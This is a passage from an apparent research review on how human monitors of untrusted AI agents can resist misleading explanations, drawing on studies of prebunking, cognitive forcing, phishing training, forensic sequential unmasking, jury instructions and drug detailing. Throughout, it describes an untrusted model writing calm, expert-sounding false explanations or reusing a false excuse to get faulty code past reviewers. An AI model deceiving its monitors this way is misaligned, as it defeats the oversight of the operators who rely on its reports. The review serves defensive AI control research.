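The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments for and against the answer led to the fewest false approvals, and Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. By d-prime, however, the full reasoning did about as well, although people who saw it were more willing to accept answers in general. Each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so even the largest differences in d-prime could be due to chance.

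In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues similarly found that those who read arguments for both answers before talking to a chatbot did better on questions the chatbot got wrong. However, their overall accuracy did not exceed the chatbot's (73% compared with 75%).

Reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing an explanation format. In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written that argument afterwards.

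*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied explanations written to make wrong answers look right. More than 200 people reported trusting these about as much as honest explanations of correct answers. The most misleading ones resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the subject. Reported trust can differ from what people decide, but the result supports the earlier concern that an untrusted model could get around a prebunking course by writing calmly.

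It seems safer to help reviewers by giving them evidence than by giving them verdicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences, sometimes with help from an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker alone correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of human raters.

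The researchers therefore left the other sentences to the AI and tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult ones. Showing people the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation made them rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Accuracy across all the sentences was 91.3% with this kind of help and 89.3% when people handled the difficult ones unaided.

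The benefit faded as raters gained experience, until the evidence no longer helped and the formats that included the AI's judgement made raters less accurate. Working monitors are probably more like the experienced raters than the new ones.

Several other studies fit this pattern:

- *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on decisions about teaching. An AI's written reasoning made them rely more on its wrong suggestions, but highlighting parts of the text did not.
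- *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on an AI, while sources helped people reject its wrong answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.
- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that the people who saw sources were also more confident in their own answers.
- In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that pointed to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%.

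Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was not trying to mislead anyone, but an untrusted model that chose the quotations for a monitor could leave out the damaging ones. The operator would need to get the evidence from another source, such as a test system the model can't change.

### Deciding before reading the AI's view

*Cognitive forcing* means making people think about a problem before they can accept an AI's answer, often by hiding the answer until they have committed to their own. This delay keeps the AI from influencing their first judgement.

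According to the review of earlier work in *AI Watchdog*, this approach has reduced uncritical acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But three versions failed in an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Forcing people to answer questions about an AI's work can also help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before they saw its draft. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Asking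 both kinds may have been no better or even worse. People thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although they were less effective.

A monitor might question assumptions by asking, "What must be true about the old login system for this change to be safe?" This directs the monitor to a fact they can check, whether or not the agent mentions it in its explanation.

By comparison, disclaimers look weak. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a study that used law school admission questions and estimation problems to test a disclaimer, highlighting and leaving answers implicit. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, people relied less on wrong advice but did not get better at judging when to rely on the AI.

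Everyone in the main experiments by Jones and by Recchia gave an answer or estimate before receiving the AI's advice, yet wrong advice still swayed many of them. Neither team included a group that skipped this step, so it may have helped somewhat. But Recchia and colleagues' participants had little to commit to. In the group without research questions, the average starting estimate was equivalent to only about a 53% chance of the correct answer. Deciding first is likely to be more useful to an engineer who can find faults in the code unaided.

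None of these experiments had reviewers judge an agent's work before reading its explanation, although some forensic laboratories withhold information from examiners in a similar way. An operator could have the engineer follow the same routine as the second AI in the previous section, recording a verdict before reading the explanation. The engineer would also have to check any new fact that changed the verdict.

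### Missing an error or being talked into it

No study here sorts reviewers' mistakes by cause, but comparing results on the same kind of task with and without an argument gives a rough idea of how many come from persuasion. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 58.0% when they saw a one-sided one, so most of the errors made with a one-sided explanation would probably have happened without persuasion. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved 47.9% of the trained model's faulty programs, which came with no argument.

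The balance was different when people already knew the answer. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students gave up a correct answer 17% of the time after a one-line message and 42% of the time after a conversation, so the conversation itself accounted for about 60% of the failures in the second group. That figure probably overstates the effect of rhetoric, because a conversation can also contain false but plausible reasoning, which a course on flattery and pressure would not help anyone refute.

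Missing a plausible error therefore seems to be the more common failure among people who cannot easily check the work. Prebunking is more useful to a monitor who has noticed a fault but might let the agent explain it away. Most monitors will be in both positions at different times, because an engineer may know the login system well but barely know the payment system.

Limiting what reviewers see can make errors harder to spot when they depend on the missing information. If 10 in every 1,000 outputs were bad and reviewers accepted outputs at the rates in Palod and colleagues' experiment, removing a one-sided explanation would lead them to catch about 0.4 more bad outputs and reject about 135 more good ones. Real monitors should do much better than people facing problems they can't solve, but the trade-off could be in the same direction when they review unfamiliar code.

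A shorter format also does not give people the knowledge they lack. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This helped them when the AI was right but did not help significantly when it was wrong.

Hiding information from reviewers does the most harm when comparing it with what they can see would have exposed a fault. If an agent's explanation says that a change affects only the login page, but the code also alters payment records, an engineer who reads both can see the mismatch. An engineer who sees only the code may assume that somebody asked for the payment change, and one who sees only a summary may never learn about it. Showing the explanation after the engineer's first verdict, instead of deleting it, would preserve this clue.

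## Field evidence from phishing, forensic science, courts and medicine

Several professions protected people's judgement from persuasion long before AI agents existed. Companies filter out phishing emails and train staff to spot the rest. Forensic laboratories control the order in which examiners receive information about a case. Judges tell jurors to ignore evidence they should not have heard, and some hospitals restrict visits from drug sales representatives.

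### Phishing training at a hospital

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link, opening an attachment or giving away a password. Phishing is the closest of the four settings to monitoring an untrusted model, because attackers change their emails when defences improve, most messages are harmless, and a single mistake can be enough for an attack to succeed.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month experiment at UC San Diego Health in 2023. The organization randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month. In four groups, employees who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and covered either phishing in general or the email they had just fallen for. In the control group, employees who clicked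 saw only an error message.

Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average, or about 17 fewer times per 1,000 emails. The choice of email mattered far more, as the table shows for four of the ten emails. The last column averages the four training groups.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
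| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training cut clicks on the weakest of these emails by two thirds but made almost no difference to clicks on the strongest. It would therefore have barely hindered an adaptive adversary that tried all four emails and kept the most successful one.

One reason for the small effect is that people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. People who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who hadn't. However, each extra static session completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds. People chose whether to finish, so the training may not have caused either difference.

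Requiring monitors to finish a course may not be enough to protect them. The hospital's annual security course was compulsory, yet employees who had completed it within the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The hospital had no untrained group to compare them with, so the course may still have had a small lasting benefit.

### Training that backfired and warnings that worked

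Training had a worse result at a large company. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied 14,733 of its employees, who each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. The company randomly chose which employees would see a training page after being fooled, and whose emails would carry a warning.

Employees assigned to training took a dangerous action, such as entering a password, in response to 4.6% of the emails, compared with 3.7% for those without training. The researchers suggest the training page may have created a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe. A monitor could similarly come to believe that an operator who runs regular tests also catches the real attacks.

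Warnings did much better. Employees took a dangerous action on 7.6% of emails without a warning, 2.5% with a short one and 2.3% with one that listed reasons for suspicion. These warnings singled out particular messages, as an adviser model does, unlike a permanent banner above a chatbot. But they appeared on every simulated phishing email and not on the harmless emails that the company's filter had flagged as suspicious. Employees may have learned that a warning always meant phishing, which would not be true of warnings from an adviser that raises false alarms.

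The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of simulated phishing arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour, and employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months. A similar button could help when many copies of an agent give different reviewers the same misleading explanation, although the harm may already be done once the first reviewer approves a change.

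Other workplaces report more success. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes an organisation that trained more than 1,300 employees and saw susceptibility to phishing fall by 52% within six to eight months. But one phishing email can fool 2% of people and another 31%, so susceptibility may have appeared to fall only because the later emails were easier to spot.

Records of repeated failures can mislead in the other direction. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns covering 19,341 university employees. Someone who had clicked on one email and seen the training page had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for someone who had not clicked. Much of that gap exists because some people are more prone to clicking than others. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance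 of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of clicking.

The increase was larger when the next email used similar tricks. If the same is true of code review, an agent that has got one false excuse past an engineer may do best to reuse it. Pages that discussed emotions or mental shortcuts, or explained how to report an email, largely eliminated the increase.

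### How long phishing training lasts

Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, found larger gains at a German state surveying office. Staff attended a compulsory three-to-four-hour tutorial that was partly about phishing. Separate groups of volunteers then sorted screenshots of ten phishing and ten legitimate emails, so the test measured how well they could tell the two apart as well as how suspicious they were.

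Average d-prime was 1.11 before the tutorial, 2.13 just after it and 1.60 four months later. About half of the gain thus remained after four months, whereas the half-lives in the prebunking trials ranged from days to weeks. Response bias did not clearly change. After six and eight months, people were no longer clearly better than before the tutorial. A follow-up study presented at the NDSS Symposium still found a benefit after five months.

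An eight-minute video shown after six months raised d-prime to 1.80. Six months after that, d-prime was still 1.77, although only 17 people took that last test. A shorter text that left out the general background did not clearly help.

These results probably look better than the hospital's because the tutorial was long and the volunteers knew they were looking for phishing. Monitors also know they are looking for faults, so in that respect the German test is closer to their work than an email that arrives while a nurse is busy. But half of the test emails were phishing, while a monitor may see one bad output in a hundred. Even right after the tutorial, people missed about a fifth of the phishing emails.

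### What mail filters stop

In *Multi-layered phishing mitigations* (2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes an attack on a financial company with about 4,000 staff. Attackers sent 1,800 malicious emails, and the filter stopped 1,750. Staff clicked on 14 of the 50 that got through. Thirteen of those clicks did no harm because the devices had up-to-date software, and the company caught the one infection within hours. The agency chose this case to illustrate the value of several layers of defence, so the filter's 97% block rate may not be typical.

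An accident in the hospital trial also suggests that filters matter a lot. The hospital had to exempt its simulated phishing emails from its ordinary mail filter. When the exemption failed for one control group in each of two months, the filter quarantined nearly all of that group's simulated emails. The filter might therefore normally block most of the emails that the training was supposed to help people resist.

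Filters are less reliable than their makers' figures suggest, though. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure includes ordinary spam, which may be easier to recognise. Technology Decisions' *Email providers' phishing nets have "big holes"* (2019) describes an academic test in which researchers concluded that existing filters could help only a little in detecting phishing.

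Filtering email is also easier than filtering an agent's explanations. A mail filter can check an email's sender, links and attachments without assessing its argument, and it can delete the whole message because the employee does not need it. An agent's reports all come from the same trusted address, and the engineer has asked for the work they describe.

### Forensic science: judging the evidence before the story

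Forensic examiners often learn things about a case that should not affect their judgement. In an early experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after being led to believe the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that found confirmation bias.

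*Sequential unmasking* controls when examiners receive such information:

1. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene and records a judgement about it.
2. The examiner then receives other relevant information, starting with whatever is most objective and least likely to bias them.
3. Irrelevant information, such as a confession, does not reach the examiner at all.

*Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that a handwriting expert should study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. Otherwise the expert may look for the suspect's letter shapes in the document and find them. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI adopted a more linear approach partly because this kind of circular reasoning had contributed to its false identification of a man named Mayfield. An engineer who has read that a function "only removes duplicate logs" might likewise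 see only that in the code.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* presents a mathematical model by Bill Thompson in response to forensic examiners who say context makes their decisions more accurate. In the model, irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence. This change in response bias can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. The model supports withholding irrelevant information, but an AI agent's explanation is often relevant to the person monitoring it.

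Examiners also tend to accept that bias exists but doubt that it affects them. *How to Minimize the Impact of Experts' Non-rational Beliefs on Their Judgments* discusses this blind spot, in which experts think that they and their own field are less biased than others, and cites a survey of 403 experienced examiners. In surveys described in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic mental health evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and suggested willpower and introspection as remedies. *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation* states that experts generally do not accept that they need procedures against bias.

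People who feel no need for protection may get little from prebunking. A laboratory that withholds a confession from examiners who feel this way still protects them.

The evidence that context can bias examiners is much clearer than the evidence on how many errors sequential unmasking prevents in working laboratories. The procedure also relies on evidence that the person supplying the context did not create. For example, a detective who believes that a suspect is guilty did not leave the fingerprint that the examiner analyzes. An untrusted model, however, writes both the code and the explanation of it.

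### Courts: telling people to ignore what they have heard

When a witness mentions inadmissible evidence, the judge may tell jurors to ignore it, which Sklansky (2015) calls an "instruction to disregard". Experiments on these instructions typically compare people who hear the evidence and the instruction with people who never hear the evidence. This is close to comparing the effect of warning people about information with the effect of limiting their exposure to it.

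*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling people to ignore it did not effectively remove its influence. Even so, appeals courts have repeatedly accepted these instructions as a sufficient safeguard, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*.

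How well people can ignore evidence seems to depend on the kind of evidence. In two experiments by Karam and Warner (2009), jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral, but when it was unusual, it still pushed them towards conviction. An engineer might therefore find it easier to ignore a routine remark from an agent than a vivid story about customers losing access to their accounts.

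The instruction is probably weaker than prebunking because it comes after people have heard the evidence and doesn't teach them how the evidence might mislead them. Jurors may also have a good reason to resist it. Courts exclude some evidence because of how the police obtained it, even though it may be true, so a juror who wants to reach the right verdict may be unwilling to ignore it. A monitor who learns that an explanation is false has no such reason to keep using it.

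The closest parallel in monitoring is when an engineer reads an agent's report and an operator later discovers that it was misleading. Telling the engineer to disregard the report and review the change again might not be enough. The jury research suggests giving the change to a colleague who has not read the report.

### Medicine: fewer visits from sales representatives

Drug companies send representatives to doctors to promote particular drugs, a practice known as *detailing*. The representatives resemble an untrusted model in that they supply useful information and also have an interest in the decision. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a 2026 review, describes the personal relationship with the representative as the main influence on what doctors intend to prescribe.

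*Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) studied 19 US medical centres that restricted visits from drug sales representatives between 2006 and 2012. It tracked the prescriptions of 2,126 doctors before and after the restrictions and, according to ENTtoday, compared them with those of 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere. The comparison group helps separate the effect of the policies from changes that affected all doctors, such as the arrival of cheaper versions of a drug.

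After the restrictions, doctors prescribed less of the promoted drugs. The changes were modest but statistically significant in six of the eight drug classes. According to Psychiatric News (2017), prescribing changed significantly at 8 of the 11 centres with stricter policies. The centres chose their own policies, so those that adopted strict ones may have been discouraging expensive drugs in other ways.

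A modest effect is not surprising, because the restrictions closed only one channel of influence. Doctors could still see advertisements, attend sponsored events and follow colleagues' habits. Some may not have known the rules. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that in interviews at two Californian universities, fewer than half of clinical researchers could describe their institution's conflict-of-interest policy. Hiding an agent's explanation but not its code comments would similarly leave a channel of influence open.

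The restrictions may also have had a downside. DeJong and Dudley warned in an editorial on the study that it is risky to keep representatives away without replacing the education they provide about new drugs. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* found that organisations with restrictions took up new medicines more slowly and used them less. This could mean that doctors avoided overpriced drugs or that patients missed out on better ones, so prescribing figures alone do not show whether doctors made better decisions.

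There is much less evidence on teaching doctors to resist sales techniques. Medical schools run courses on conflicts of interest, but it is unclear whether these change what doctors prescribe. The review of new medicines cites a study in which doctors from medical schools that restricted contact with the industry were less likely to prescribe new drugs. These doctors had less contact with representatives as students and may also have learned to distrust them, so the study cannot separate the two effects. In another study it cites, restrictions on gifts reduced the use of new medicines more than rules that only required disclosure. This gives some support for restricting influence rather than only informing people about it, although gifts are a different kind of influence from arguments.

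### Why these fields cannot settle the comparison

Limiting exposure appears to work best against phishing, but comparing the filter's 97% with training's 1.7 points would be unfair to training. The filter handled a whole attack, including the easiest emails to recognise, while the hospital tested people on emails it had deliberately let past the filter. The jury experiments are better evidence against relying on warnings, because they included a comparison group that had never heard the evidence. In medicine, restricting exposure helped only partly, and in forensic science the best-known method mostly reorders information instead of removing it.

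None of these studies randomly assigned some workers to thorough training and others to restricted information, then measured the same decisions in both groups. Lain and colleagues came closest by testing training and warnings in the same company, but everyone in their study saw the full emails.

Most of the studies also measured only one of the two kinds of error an operator needs to know about. The hospital and company trials counted dangerous clicks but not legitimate emails wrongly ignored, so an employee who ignored every email would have had a perfect score. Reinheimer and colleagues measured both kinds of error, but they tested only training.

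The persuaders in these studies were also weaker opponents than an untrusted model could be. Real phishers adapt, but the simulated emails came from fixed templates that nobody revised after seeing who had clicked. Sales representatives can adjust their pitch to a doctor, but much more slowly than a model can.
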